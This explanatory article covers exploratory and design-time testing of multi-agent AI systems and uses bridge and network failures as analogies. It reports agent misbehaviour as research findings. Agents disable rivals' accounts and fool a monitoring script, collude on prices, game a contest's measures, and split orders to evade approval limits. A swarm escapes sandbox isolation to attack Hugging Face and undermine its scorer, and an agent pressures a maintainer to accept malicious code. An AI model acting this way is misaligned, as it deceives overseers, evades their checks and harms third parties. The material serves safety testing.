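# Exploratory testing for unanticipated failures in multi-agent AI systems

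## What exploratory testing of AI agent groups is

Exploratory testing of AI agent groups means running several AI agents together, watching what they do, and using each observation to decide what to run next. It is used to find failures that nobody listed beforehand, especially those that appear only when agents affect one another. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents were asked to manage job queues on a system with finite bandwidth. In one run, the agents sent 2.4 million job requests, of which the system accepted 117. Any one of those agents would presumably have got its jobs through if it had been alone on the system.

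The practice is young. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) complained that developers build and test AI systems in isolation even though those systems will soon interact. A later call for research proposals, Schmidt Sciences' *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, still includes a request for a method of red-teaming (deliberately attacking or provoking a system to expose its weaknesses) that can reveal new collective failures at scale.

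### Agents, runs and traces

An agent is a language model that acts over many steps through tools, usually with some memory. *ProbeAgent* (2026), a paper on diagnosing agent failures, divides an agent into the model and a "harness", the software that manages the model's context, the flow of execution and when the agent stops. Two agents with the same model but different harnesses can behave differently, so a tester has to record both the model and the harness. Hammond and colleagues reserve the word "agent" for the more autonomous and goal-directed systems, but acknowledge that the line is not always clear.

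A multi-agent system is two or more agents that affect one another through messages, shared resources or a shared environment. Some formal definitions are narrower. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), a benchmark for tracing failures to their source, defines the system as a finite set of agents collaborating on one task, with a rule that uses the history so far to choose which agent acts at each step. This describes a team of agents taking turns for one owner, and most current deployments look like that, according to Schmidt Sciences. The definition excludes agents that belong to different people and interact on the same infrastructure without having agreed on a task.

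A configuration is the full setup of a test: the models, the number of agents, and their roles, tools, connections and task. A run is one complete execution of a configuration. For instance, Anthropic gave each swarm of agents 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game, and varied the model, swarm size and prompt. Each combination of these was a configuration.

One run per configuration is rarely enough. In another of Anthropic's experiments, researchers told three agents to rewrite the same software, each in a different programming language. At first, none of the agents knew about the others. The researchers ran this 120 times per model. With Claude Mythos 5, 98% of the runs ended in a truce, and the other two or three ended some other way. A tester who ran it only once would most likely have seen a truce and missed the other outcomes.

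The trace is the record of a run. *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (2026) writes a trace as a tuple T = (A, M, R, S):

- A is the set of agents with their declared roles.
- M is the stream of time-stamped messages, each with a sender and a receiver.
- R holds what tools and searches returned.
- S holds the state of the outside world.

All four parts can matter. The job-queue agents had no other means of coordinating, so the evidence of that failure lies in R and S, and a tester who read only the messages would have found little evidence of it. Written reasoning, where the tester can get it, can also show what an agent intended. In the rewriting experiment, one agent planned to make its own program report itself as "typescript" so that a rival's monitoring script would mistake it for the rival's program. In the action log alone, the wrong label would have looked like a bug.

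A single failure differs from a failure mode, which is a distinct, repeatable way in which a system does something harmful or fails to do its job. *ProbeLLM* (2026), which searches for failures in single language models, builds the difference into its scoring. If a search finds K failure modes, with n_k failures in mode k, its score can be

U = min(n₁, m) + min(n₂, m) + … + min(n_K, m)

where m is a cap on how many failures count per mode. Set m at 5. A search that turns up 50 failures of a single mode scores 5, while a search that turns up ten modes with five failures each scores 50, although both found 50 failures. The cap rewards breadth and still pays for a few repeats of each mode, because one odd result could be an accident. In practice the repeats can be few: *ProbeAgent* reports 1,244 explained failures and 536 descriptions of failure modes, which works out at a little over two failures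 per description.

### Exploratory and confirmatory tests

In an exploratory test, the tester has no fixed list of failures to check and decides what to try next based on what they have seen so far. A confirmatory test checks one failure or hypothesis stated in advance. For example, testing whether eight seller agents with a private channel agree on a minimum price is confirmatory. Putting eight seller agents in a market and reading what happens is exploratory, and may well have led the tester to ask about minimum prices.

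Confirmatory testing tends to reuse findings from exploratory testing. Stoica (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, derived 14 failure modes from a close reading of 150 traces. *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* then uses those 14 as a fixed set of yes-or-no labels for each trace. This makes traces easy to compare, but the labels can't record any other kind of failure.

Software testers drew the distinction decades before language models existed. Cem Kaner coined the term "exploratory testing". DevelopSense's *Where Do You Want To Go Today?* (2015), the slides of a talk that its speaker calls a personal memoir, dates the term to 1983, when Kaner was preparing the book *Testing Computer Software*. Bach (2015), in *History of Definitions of ET*, gives the book's publication in 1988 as the first known use and adds that, by Kaner's account, some of the text goes back to 1983. Early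 definitions were loose, and one was "whatever comes to mind". In *Exploratory Testing Explained*, James Bach (2003) gives the definition that stuck, which he calls the favourite among his colleagues: "simultaneous learning, test design, and test execution". Testing is exploratory to the extent that the tester controls the design of the tests while performing them and uses what she learns to design better ones.

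That wording makes exploration a matter of degree, with a fully scripted test at one end and pure improvisation at the other. Bach eventually dropped the term from his own methodology because, in his view, all testing is exploratory to some degree. He may be right about human testers, but the term is still useful for AI models, since a fixed benchmark with a fixed score is very close to the scripted end. Kaner records a longer definition, worked out after meetings in 2006, that includes the interpretation of results alongside learning, design and execution. Interpretation is much of the work with agent groups, because a person or a program has to read the traces.

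Bach advises exploratory testers to watch for "anything unusual or mysterious", whereas scripted testers need only look at what the script mentions. This advice carries over well to groups of AI agents. In one of his sample assignments, for a program that helps people make decisions, the tester starts from an ordinary case and adds options and factors until the program hangs, crashes or will not go further. In an exploratory scaling study, researchers similarly increase the number of agents, the running time, the variety or the connections, and record what changes.

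Two of Bach's other points apply less well to groups of agents. He argues that a scripted test which found nothing the first time will probably find nothing the second time. That holds for software that behaves much the same on each execution. *FLARE* (2026), a paper on automated testing of multi-agent systems, stresses that language models do not behave this way. Repeating a configuration can therefore be a way of exploring. Bach also warns that exploratory testing loses its power when the loop from result to next test is long, slow or expensive, and a 12-hour run with dozens of agents is all three. Testers can use shorter and smaller runs, but they will then miss anything that needs more time or more agents to appear. This trade-off seems to be the most serious practical objection to the approach.

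### Known kinds of failure and unnamed ones

A failure is unanticipated if its failure mode was not on the list of hazards that people drew up before the system ran. The word is therefore relative to a list, and a good list shrinks what counts. One broad starting point is the classification by Hammond and colleagues, which depends on whether people want the agents to cooperate and on how far the agents' objectives coincide. It has three kinds of failure:

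- Miscoordination: agents share an objective and still cannot align their behaviour. Two models in a driving simulation, one trained on US rules for giving way to emergency vehicles and one on Indian rules, failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 trials, against 2 of 40 for models without the special training.
- Conflict: agents with different objectives end up with an outcome that some alternative would improve for at least one of them at no cost to the rest. The agents with rival programming languages disabled each other's accounts and ran scripts that killed each other's processes.
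- Collusion: agents cooperate where people want them to compete. In a pricing game run by Anthropic, sellers with no direct channel matched prices to the penny through a public listings board.

Hammond and colleagues call these three "failure modes", though each covers many failure modes in the narrower sense of a repeatable failure. They expect miscoordination to ease as models become more capable, while conflict and collusion could get worse, because in those cases the agents' own objectives are at odds with what people want. They also list seven risk factors that can lead to any of the three: information asymmetries, network effects, selection pressures, destabilising dynamics, commitment and trust problems, emergent agency (a group acquires goals or capabilities that its members lack) and security weaknesses. They treat failures caused by plain incompetence or vulnerability as separate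 from all three.

Exploration can add a good deal even when the class of failure is already known, as it was for the job-queue failure. Hammond and colleagues had warned a year and a half earlier that agents using common resources, including web services, could quickly deplete them. A hazard list based on their report would have included this risk, but not the behaviour that did the damage, the number of agents it took or the severity, all of which an engineer needs to know to prevent the failure.

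Failures that nobody had named are harder to illustrate. In several runs of the rewriting experiment with Mythos 5, the agents organised a performance contest between the three languages, and the losers handed over the codebase and gave up their users' instructions. The agent working in Rust, one of the three languages, had meanwhile reasoned about which measures would look neutral but still favour Rust. The contest ended a fight, which seems good, but the agents had negotiated among themselves a procedure that left two of the three original orders unfulfilled. This is not a clear example of an unnamed failure, since commitment is one of the seven risk factors, but probably few hazard lists would have included such a contest.

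A tester can write a detector in advance, such as a count of rejected requests, only for a class of failure that is already known. For any other behaviour, someone must first decide whether it is a failure at all. Testers call the difficulty of making this decision the test oracle problem.

### Why nobody can list all the interactions

Making the list longer can't cover every way in which the agents could interact, because the number of possible groups grows too quickly with the number of agents. Among n agents, there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs and 2ⁿ − n − 1 groups of two or more. The second figure is the total number of possible sets, 2ⁿ, minus the empty set and the n sets with a single member.

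| Agents | Pairs | Groups of two or more |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 4 |
| 10 | 45 | 1,013 |
| 30 | 435 | about 1.07 billion |
| 80 | 3,160 | about 1.2 × 10²⁴ |

The order and timing of agents' actions add to the number of cases to test. Ten agents that each act once can do so in 3,628,800 different orders. The Alan Turing Institute's *Multi-Agent System Testing* concludes that combinatorial explosion makes comprehensive testing infeasible beyond small numbers of agents.

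The count overstates the problem in some systems. Ten copies of one model with the same role and the same connections are interchangeable at the start, so the 1,013 groups reduce to nine cases, one for each size from two to ten. If one of the ten agents is a central coordinator and the others talk only to it, there are 9 direct links instead of 45. But copies stop being interchangeable as soon as they read different messages, because their contexts then differ, and agents with no direct link can still conflict over a shared resource. The formula counts the groups in which a failure could arise, and although most of them are probably harmless, nobody knows beforehand which ones are not.

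Expected behaviour is also hard to write down. *FLARE* points out that the definitions of what agents should do are scattered across prompts, agent descriptions, code comments and configuration files, so a tester often has no single specification to compare a run with.

### The working loop

Testers can't test every possible case, so they sample. Bach describes a cycle of asking a question, designing a test, running it and adjusting. Agent groups require extra steps because results vary between runs and someone eventually has to judge how much the testing has missed.

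1. Choose a configuration. The first may be an ordinary case, and later ones follow whatever looked odd in earlier runs.
2. Run it, more than once if the budget allows.
3. Read the trace, including tool results and the state of the environment as well as the messages.
4. Recognise a failure. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* defines the responsible agent as the one that acted at the step where the failure arose. For a group failure there may be no such step: each of 2.4 million requests was close to harmless.
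5. Reproduce it. *ProbeAgent* builds new tests that change the task around the failure and keep the condition that supposedly caused it, then checks whether the same agent makes the same mistake. At this point the work turns confirmatory.
6. Estimate what is left, for instance from how often recent runs have still produced a failure mode that nobody had seen before.
7. Continue with a changed configuration, or stop.

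## What analysis before deployment finds and misses

Design-time analysis uses a system's design to identify possible failures before anyone runs the system. It requires far fewer resources than running dozens of agents for 12 hours. It also produces a list of hazards, and a later failure counts as anticipated only if it is on that list.

The main methods are easiest to compare on one small system. Suppose a firm hands its purchasing to three agents. The buyer reads requests from staff, chooses a supplier and drafts an order. The checker compares the order with the request and the firm's spending limit, then approves or rejects it. The payer pays for whatever the checker approves. All three run on the same language model and share a folder containing the list of suppliers.

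### Failure mode and effects analysis

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) goes back to the US military of the late 1940s. The analyst lists the components of the system and writes down how each could fail and what would follow. She then scores each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood and detectability, where 10 means that the failure is very hard to detect. Here is one row for the purchasing system, with invented scores:

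| Component | Failure | Effect | Severity | Likelihood | Detectability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checker | Approves an order for ten times the requested quantity | The firm pays for goods it cannot use | 7 | 3 | 6 |

The product of the scores is 126 out of a possible 1,000, and the firm would work on the rows with the highest products first. After reading just this row, an engineer may add a software rule, independent of any language model, that rejects any order whose quantity differs from the request.

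To fill in the row, the analyst has to know how the component tends to fail. Engineers know this for pumps and valves, but much less well for agents, whose pattern of strengths and weaknesses differs from a human's. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), a report from Australia's Gradient Institute, gives an invented example. A forecasting agent that handles complex market data well misreads "10.5K units" on a bar chart as "105K". A procurement agent then orders materials for 105,000 units, a planning agent rearranges the factory, and a logistics agent books a fleet of trucks. An analyst could have written the row for the misread chart only if she had realized that such a capable agent might fail at such a simple task.

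The likelihood score is even less reliable, and for now a likelihood of 3 is mostly a guess. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, that real-world data on agent failures is scarce. Public incident databases mostly record harms that have already become public, and firms don't disclose the subtler failures they find internally.

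### Independent failures

Fault tree analysis runs in the opposite direction. The analyst starts from an accident, such as payment for goods that nobody wanted, and works back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. Where two failures must coincide, she usually multiplies their probabilities. Say that the buyer gets one order in 100 wrong, and that the checker, tested on its own, misses one wrong order in 20. Over 10,000 orders, the tree predicts

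10,000 × 1/100 × 1/20 = 5 wrong payments.

This holds only if the checker's misses are independent of the buyer's mistakes. If both agents make errors on the same kind of invoice because they run on the same model, the checker might miss half of the buyer's errors, and the firm would then make 50 wrong payments.

Correlation of this sort is real, although nobody has measured it for purchasing agents. Reid and colleagues cite a study by Kim and co-workers of more than 350 language models, in which two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Answering the same questions is a little different from checking another model's work. Reid and colleagues also cite a study by Barrak that is closer to the purchasing case. In a pipeline with a planner, an executor and a critic, a flawed initial plan was the best single predictor of failure, and the later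 agents corrected only a small fraction of the earlier errors.

### Unsafe control actions

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) for accidents in which no component fails. The analyst starts with the losses that the firm wants to avoid. She then draws a control structure, a diagram of who gives commands to whom and what feedback comes back. For each command, or control action, she considers four ways in which it could be unsafe:

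- the controller doesn't give it when the situation requires it
- the controller gives it when it causes harm
- it comes too early, too late or in the wrong order
- it stops too soon or goes on too long.

In the purchasing system, the checker's approval is a control action. It is unsafe if, for example, the checker's copy of the spending limit is out of date. The analyst then asks how this could happen. Perhaps the checker reads the limit when a $15,000 order is opened on Monday, the manager lowers the limit from $20,000 to $10,000 on Tuesday, and the checker approves the order on Wednesday. Every agent has followed its instructions, so an FMEA that looked only for broken components could easily miss this. The remedy is to make the checker read the limit at the moment of approval.

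Reid and colleagues (2026) tell a very similar story about a procurement agent that checks its authority once, at the start of a negotiation lasting several days. The limit on its authority changes during the negotiation, and the agent closes the deal above the new limit. The firm's practical recourse is then the marketplace's dispute process. Reid and colleagues recommend checking authority again at every privileged action.

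Published comparisons of the methods are small and come mostly from transport. In a 2015 experiment, Asim Abdulkhaleq and Stefan Wagner had 21 students apply fault tree analysis, FMEA and STPA to the software of a train door, an anti-lock brake and a collision-avoidance system. The students identified more software safety requirements with STPA, but it took inexperienced analysts longer. Sardar Muhammad Sulaman and colleagues later applied both FMEA and STPA to a forward-collision system for cars. The results were broadly similar, though FMEA found more component failures while STPA found more software errors and slightly more interaction errors. This suggests that a firm should use both if it can afford to. Such comparisons can only rank the methods against each other, because nobody has a complete list of hazards that would show how many each method missed.

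In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025), Simon Mylius applied STPA to a published sketch of a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough to run) for an agent working inside an AI company. He derived a list of unsafe control actions and concluded that the method can identify causes that an unstructured analysis may miss.

### Parts and links that nobody drew

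FMEA starts from a list of parts, and STPA starts from a diagram of the links between parts. Drawing the diagram often makes people notice a missing feedback loop, but only among parts they have already thought of.

An analyst can easily miss that the shared folder links the buyer to the payer. A diagram of commands and messages will have arrows from buyer to checker and from checker to payer, but the analyst may well treat the folder as storage. If the buyer guesses a supplier's bank details and saves them there, the payer may treat the guess as a fact.

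Something similar happened in the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a chat and a file system. Reid and colleagues report that OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people in mid-2025. When o3 asked Claude Sonnet to look up the list, Sonnet created an empty file with a matching name, and every agent that later came across the file took it as proof that the list existed. Four agents searched for four days, although people repeatedly told them there was no list. The agents ran on different models, but that alone didn't prevent the error from spreading.

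A part missing from the list can be just as much of a problem. The firm may have designed its system on the assumption that suppliers are people. If a supplier starts using a sales agent, the purchasing system has a fourth agent, which the firm doesn't control. The list of parts is then wrong, even though no one at the firm has changed anything.

Many firms may have no diagram to analyse. The 2026 report, which draws on conversations with industry, found that firms rarely connect agents to each other by design. Coding tools that start their own helper agents are the main exception. Elsewhere, agents belonging to different employees may interact through shared documents, calendars or code, and nobody will have analysed these links because nobody planned them.

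### Six failure modes to start from

An analyst can also use an existing list of failures. Reid and colleagues' 2025 report describes six failure modes for systems in which one organisation controls every agent. The right-hand column below applies each one to the purchasing system.

| Failure mode | What goes wrong | In the purchasing system |
|---|---|---|
| Cascading reliability failure | Agents accept one agent's error and build on it | The buyer misreads a quantity, and the others approve and pay |
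| Inter-agent communication failure | A message loses or changes its meaning on the way | The buyer writes "cleared", meaning in stock, and the checker reads it as authorised |
| Monoculture collapse | Agents on the same or similar models fail on the same input | One forged invoice fools all three |
| Conformity bias | Agents reinforce each other's error until it looks like agreement | The checker doubts a supplier but gives way because the buyer sounds certain |
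| Deficient theory of mind | An agent misjudges what another knows or will do | The buyer assumes that the checker has seen a contract that only the buyer has read |
| Mixed motive dynamics | Each agent pursues its own target and the firm loses | The buyer, judged on speed, splits an order to stay under the limit |

Monoculture collapse and conformity bias can look identical in a trace, since in both cases the agents agree on something false. Monoculture exists before the agents communicate, and the usual remedy is to mix models. The firm can reduce conformity, which arises during communication, by hiding the agents' answers from each other until all have replied.

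To illustrate mixed motives, Reid and colleagues imagine a retailer with two agents, one that keeps products in stock and one that limits the cash tied up in stock. The stock agent orders three months of reserves, and the cash agent delays the orders. The stock agent marks every order as "critical". The cash agent then requires the finance chief's approval for anything above $10,000, so the stock agent splits its orders into purchases of $9,999. The retailer loses its bulk discounts and ends up with both shortages and surpluses, even though each agent technically meets its target.

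This example is invented, like the others in the report. Human buyers also split orders to avoid approval limits, so an experienced auditor could have listed that step as a hazard. The whole escalation, in which each agent responds to the other's moves, would have been harder to foresee.

The report doesn't claim that its list of six is complete, and the list reflects what seemed most pressing in July 2025. The report concentrates on agents that fail because they are unreliable, on the grounds that most organisational risk then came from too little capability, although it also tells readers to watch for strategic deception. A year later, agents in an OpenAI test coordinated a real cyberattack. A firm that had copied the list without its caveats would have been looking mainly for unreliable agents.

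### Testing in stages

Reid and colleagues don't regard analysis on paper, or even testing before deployment, as sufficient. They recommend four stages, each with more exposure to real harm than the last:

1. Simulations and probing, in which the agents work through simplified scenarios.
2. Sandboxed testing, with realistic constraints but full isolation or a realistic simulation of the environment.
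3. Pilot programmes, in which the agents do real work on a limited scale, with extra controls and closer human oversight.
4. Full deployment, with monitoring for known failures and some route, such as user feedback, for discovering unknown ones.

The purchasing agents might start with made-up orders, then work with a copy of the accounts system, and then handle real orders for office supplies. If a result doesn't fit those from earlier stages, the firm should investigate before moving on.

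People watch the pilot stage closely, and according to the report, this may mask coordination problems that emerge once they step back.

The report also suggests correcting for the gap between simulation and deployment by multiplying the simulated failure rate p by a safety factor n, which should be larger the less the tester trusts the simulation. If the agents pay the wrong supplier in 2% of simulated runs and n is 3, the firm should plan for 6%. This is sensible for failures that have appeared at least once, but if p is zero, p × n is zero however large n is. A failure that needs a hundred agents or a month of running will have an observed rate of zero in an afternoon's simulation with three agents. Reid and colleagues do warn against taking a lack of observed failures as evidence that there are none, and for rare failures they prefer adversarial tests and deliberate disruptions to many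 repetitions under normal conditions.

### When nobody can list the activities

The August 2026 report has the same four authors as its predecessor plus a fifth, so it isn't an independent second opinion. Its main addition is to go beyond the single organisation. Reid and colleagues distinguish three tiers by how much common governance the agents have:

- Singular governance: one organisation controls every agent.
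- Federated governance: several organisations bring their agents into a shared environment, such as a marketplace, under agreed rules.
- Open environments: agents deal with strangers on public infrastructure, and no central authority governs them.

New failure modes appear at each tier. Under federated governance, they include collusion and the exhaustion of shared resources. Open environments add Sybil attacks, in which one agent poses as many. For each one, the report discusses which controls are available and who could apply them. Often the firm that deployed the agent can't. For example, the purchasing firm can make its checker read the spending limit again, but it can't make a supplier disclose which model its sales agent runs on.

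The report also describes a problem with conventional risk assessment, which requires the assessor to list all of a system's activities before approving it. No one can write that list for an agent with a broad remit, so assessors won't approve many such systems, and these never get past the experimental phase. The usual solution is to narrow the agent's permitted actions until they can be listed. This would work for the purchasing agents, which could exchange fixed forms and pay only suppliers that a person has approved, but it would defeat the purpose of an assistant meant to do whatever staff need.

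Reid and colleagues raise two alternatives without choosing between them. Assessors could approve an agent's plans instead of the agent, or they could treat the agent like an apprentice and let evidence of its fitness build up. They add that the apprentice comparison is imperfect because nobody can punish an AI system or hold it to account. The apprentice approach partly resembles exploratory testing, because what the agent has done so far would determine what it may do next.

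### Scenarios

*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) starts with a domain and looks for harm to society at large. It uses two scenarios. In one, a smart electricity grid with several levels of control, it identifies four patterns: herding by trading agents that makes prices volatile, tacit collusion, chaotic markets caused by a mixture of different agents, and forms of communication that emerge among the agents. In the other, on social welfare, it identifies a fifth pattern, which it calls implicit social scoring.

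A purchasing scenario might have thousands of firms running the same three agents. One supplier cuts its price a little, and every buyer switches to it at once. The supplier raises its price in response to the surge, and every buyer leaves for the next cheapest supplier. The Australian report describes this kind of cycle for markets such as insurance and energy retail. An FMEA of one firm would not reveal the cycle, because everything works inside each firm.

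Darius and colleagues use scenarios to predict emergent behaviour, which they define as behaviour of the whole system that people cannot deduce from the behaviour of its individual components. There is some tension here, because the definition seems to rule out finding such behaviour through written scenarios. In practice, they rely heavily on precedent, surveying risk examples in the existing literature and building on recent research. Herding and tacit collusion, for example, are familiar from human markets. Scenarios are useful for working out how a known class of failure could occur in a new setting. They are probably much less useful for finding classes of failure that have no precedent, and they provide no measured rate or critical size.

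### Were the incidents of 2026 anticipated?

Anderson (2026), a research strategist at the Cooperative AI Foundation, argues in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that the recent incidents were foreseen. He discusses three cases. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. During a test by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Mythos 5 pressured the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. In an espionage campaign disclosed in November 2025, hackers had Claude split harmful work into innocent-looking pieces for sub-agents.

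"None of this was unanticipated," he writes, citing two papers. Hammond and colleagues warned of groups with dangerous capabilities or goals that no single member has. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* warned of rogue swarms, social engineering by several agents, and attacks broken into harmless-looking parts. Both papers date from the first half of 2025, before all three disclosures.

Ajeya Cotra, who took part in an outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack, wrote that it surprised her. The investigators found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had found ways to exchange messages, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. She had assumed that a few agents had broken out separately. Most of the attackers were trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could undermine it, whereas she had assumed that they wanted the answers to their test.

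These two accounts are compatible. As with the job queues, people can know the class of a failure beforehand without knowing where, when or at what size it will occur. Anderson is right about the class, but a warning as broad as "groups of agents may acquire dangerous goals" is easier to get right because it would have fitted many incidents that never happened. The warnings had also changed practice very little. Anderson finds hardly any multi-agent evaluations in the documents that AI companies publish with their models. He also mentions a 2026 study by Papadopoulos and co-workers, which found that the risk of misaligned ideas spreading between agents is easy to mitigate at present. He suggests that this finding may reflect how hard it is to simulate realistic spread. If so, researchers can identify a class of failure correctly, test for it and still misjudge its size.

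Cotra's surprise doesn't show that the class was unforeseen. It reflects only one person's expectation, which she formed at the start of the investigation, after OpenAI had announced the incident. Still, even knowing that an attack had taken place and that several models were involved, she underestimated the number of agents by a factor of a hundred or more. Anderson, writing the same week the investigators reported, described the swarm's goal as getting the answers to its evaluations, which is the assumption Cotra had to give up. He cautioned that many details were still unclear.

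Whether the attack was unanticipated depends on OpenAI's hazard list for those tests, and neither writer says what was on it. A careful analysis could have missed the attack because these were nominally 1,200 separate tests with one agent each. An FMEA would have listed one agent and its sandbox (the closed environment meant to contain it), and an STPA diagram would have had no arrow from one agent to another. Even an analyst who knew the literature on collusion would have needed a reason to draw that arrow, and after drawing it she would have had no basis for deciding whether to worry about three agents or 700.

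## How bridges, networks and markets failed at sizes nobody had tested

Engineers have had the same problem with people on a footbridge, computers on a network, telephone switches and trading programs. They had analysed the parts and often tested them, but each system failed once enough parts interacted. The footbridge is the most instructive case because engineers later put growing numbers of people back on it and worked out how many it took to make it fail.

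### The Millennium Bridge

The London Millennium Bridge is a shallow suspension bridge for pedestrians, 333 metres long in three spans. It opened on 10 June 2000, and up to 100,000 people crossed it that day, with as many as 2,000 on it at once. Ingenia's *Stabilising the London Millennium Bridge*, written by two engineers from Arup, the bridge's engineering firm, reports that the deck swayed sideways when it was crowded and settled when people left or stopped walking. At the worst moments people had to hold on to the balustrades. The bridge closed two days after it opened.

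The designers had followed the British standard of the time, BS 5400, which required them to check the vertical vibration that a single pedestrian causes. Hauksson (2005), in *Dynamic Behaviour of Footbridges Subjected to Pedestrian-Induced Vibrations*, later analysed the bridge under British and international standards, and the results indicated that people would find it comfortable. Sideways forces had received little attention. A walker's sideways force is only about a tenth of the vertical force, and the sideways forces of people walking out of step should largely cancel.

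This reasoning holds while the deck is still, but when the deck moves, people adjust their steps to keep their balance, which can make it move more.

Some engineers had seen this before, when a German footbridge swayed under 300 to 400 people in 1972 and a road bridge in Auckland swayed under a crowd of demonstrators in 1975. But few practising engineers knew of these cases, and according to Ingenia, no published description included a measurement of the force, so even a designer who knew of them had no figures to use in calculations. As with the job queues and the Hugging Face attack, existing records covered the class of failure but not its size.

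Arup began its crowd tests with 100 people in July 2000. The most telling test came in December, on the north span. Newland was the independent adviser to the bridge's main funder, and his *Vibration of the London Millennium Footbridge* describes how people walked back and forth at the pace most likely to make the span sway while the testers added more walkers in steps. The sway grew only slightly until 166 people were walking, then increased so violently that the testers stopped. The span can hold perhaps 700 people, so a test with 150 would have used about a fifth of its capacity and found nothing wrong.

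### The critical number of walkers

Dallard, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2001), in *The London Millennium Footbridge*, found that the sideways force from pedestrians depends on the movement of the deck. This gives a formula for the critical number of walkers, N, which Hauksson derives roughly as follows:

1. On average, a walker pushes sideways with a force k times the speed of the deck under her feet. From the crowd tests, k is about 300 newtons for each metre per second.
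2. The span moves most in the middle and not at all at its ends. If the middle moves at speed v, another point moves at φv, where φ lies between 0 and 1. A push at that point also has only φ times as much effect on the sway of the span. The walker's contribution is therefore kφ²v.
3. The swaying span has the shape of a sine curve, for which the average of φ² is ½. N walkers spread evenly along it contribute ½Nkv.
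4. The bridge's own damping resists with a force of 4πcfMv. Here f is the frequency of the sway and M is the modal mass, meaning the mass that effectively takes part in it. The damping ratio c compares the damping with the amount that would just prevent any oscillation.
5. The two forces balance when ½Nkv = 4πcfMv, so

N = 8πcfM/k.

With fewer than N walkers, damping removes energy faster than the walkers add it, and any sway dies out. With more, the sway grows.

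The speed v cancels, so there is no critical amount of sway, as Low and Burnton conclude in *Footbridge Design for Synchronous Lateral Excitation*. Doubling the sway quadruples both the energy the walkers add and the energy damping removes. An inspector who measured a small, steady movement would therefore have learned little about how close the crowd was to the limit.

For the north span, Strogatz, Abrams and colleagues (2005), in *Crowd synchrony on the Millennium Bridge*, give a modal mass of 113,000 kg, a frequency of 1.03 Hz and a damping ratio of 0.0075. Putting these in gives

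N = 8π × 0.0075 × 1.03 × 113,000 / 300 ≈ 73,

which is less than half of the 166 in the test. A small part of the gap comes from the procedure. Near the critical number the sway builds up very slowly, so testers who keep adding people overshoot. Strogatz and colleagues corrected their own model for this, and the size of the correction suggests an overshoot of around a tenth. Low and Burnton also report that the instability did not always start as soon as the crowd passed the limit. It seemed to need a trigger, such as a gust of wind.

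Most of the remaining gap probably comes from k. The single value of 300 covers a whole range of frequencies, and a k of about 132 would fit the north-span test. Overestimating k makes a design more cautious, but the discrepancy is still large for a quantity that engineers measured on the bridge itself, with people whose way of walking wasn't going to change.

Rearranged, the formula gives the damping ratio required for a crowd of a given size: c = Nk/(8πfM). Arup allowed for two people per square metre, or about 1,150 people on the centre span, where the deck is about 4 metres wide. Assuming a modal mass of half the span's weight, about 144 tonnes, and a frequency of 0.49 Hz, the required damping ratio is roughly 0.19, or 19%. Ingenia puts it at over 20%. The bridge's original damping was 1% or less.

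Arup therefore installed 37 viscous dampers, which work like car shock absorbers, and over 50 tuned masses that absorb vibration. In January 2002, 2,000 people walked across three times at different speeds, and Newland reports that the movement was typically less than a sixth of the agreed limits. The revised British standard also requires a check for sideways movement.

After the discovery in London, engineers could predict the problem. Brownjohn, Fok and colleagues describe a 140-metre steel footbridge that analysis had predicted would sway uncomfortably under crowds. They tested it with up to 150 walkers to check this prediction.

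### Did the walkers fall into step?

The popular explanation of the sway is that the crowd synchronised. Strogatz and colleagues modelled each pedestrian as an oscillator with a natural walking rhythm that the bridge's movement can shift. In their simulations, the sway and the synchrony appear together once the crowd reaches a critical size. That size depends on how many people have a natural rhythm close to the bridge's. If the crowd's rhythms are twice as spread out, the critical size doubles.

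The model reproduces the crowd test, but *Crowd synchrony on the Millennium Bridge* estimates one parameter, the walkers' sensitivity to the sway, from that same test, so the match is weaker support than it seems. The paper also describes the equation for the walkers as "hypothetical but testable".

In *Emergence of the London Millennium Bridge instability without synchronisation*, Belykh, Bocian and colleagues (2021) argue that the bridge's sway causes any synchrony among walkers, not the other way round. When two people put a foot down at the same moment, leaning in opposite directions, their sideways forces cancel. If the deck then moves a little to the left, one leg's angle becomes steeper and the other's shallower, so the forces no longer cancel and the difference pushes the deck further left. Over many steps, walkers can add net energy to the bridge even if they pay no attention to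 each other's rhythm.

In one of three simulated crowds, the walkers could not adjust their timing at all, and the bridge still became unstable. In another, the walkers had a strong tendency to synchronise but did so only after the sway had begun. Records from about 30 other bridges also contain little evidence of people walking in step. The most definitive study, of a Japanese bridge, estimated that 20% of people were in step. On the Clifton Suspension Bridge in Bristol, a crowd set off two modes of sideways vibration at once, and neither matched the average walking rhythm.

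The case made by Belykh and colleagues seems stronger. Allan McRobie, a Cambridge engineer, is an author of both papers. The case rests on simplified models of walkers, however, and Belykh and colleagues acknowledge that researchers don't know which rule people use to place their feet on a moving surface. Under one of two plausible rules, a walker may even reduce the bridge's motion.

The dispute matters in practice because a designer who blames synchrony may conclude that a bridge with a frequency of 0.4 Hz is safe, since no one walks slowly enough to match it. Belykh and colleagues consider this a dangerous mistake. A varied crowd also offers much less protection if walkers don't need to be in step to make a bridge sway. The engineers fixed the bridge years before anyone had settled the cause. Arup's formula holds under either explanation, because k is a measured average and doesn't depend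 on a theory of why people push as they do.

### Congestion collapse on the early internet

In October 1986, the data rate between Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory and the University of California, 400 yards away, fell from 32,000 bits per second to 40. In *Congestion Avoidance and Control* (1988), Van Jacobson, who worked at the laboratory, called this the first of a series of "congestion collapses".

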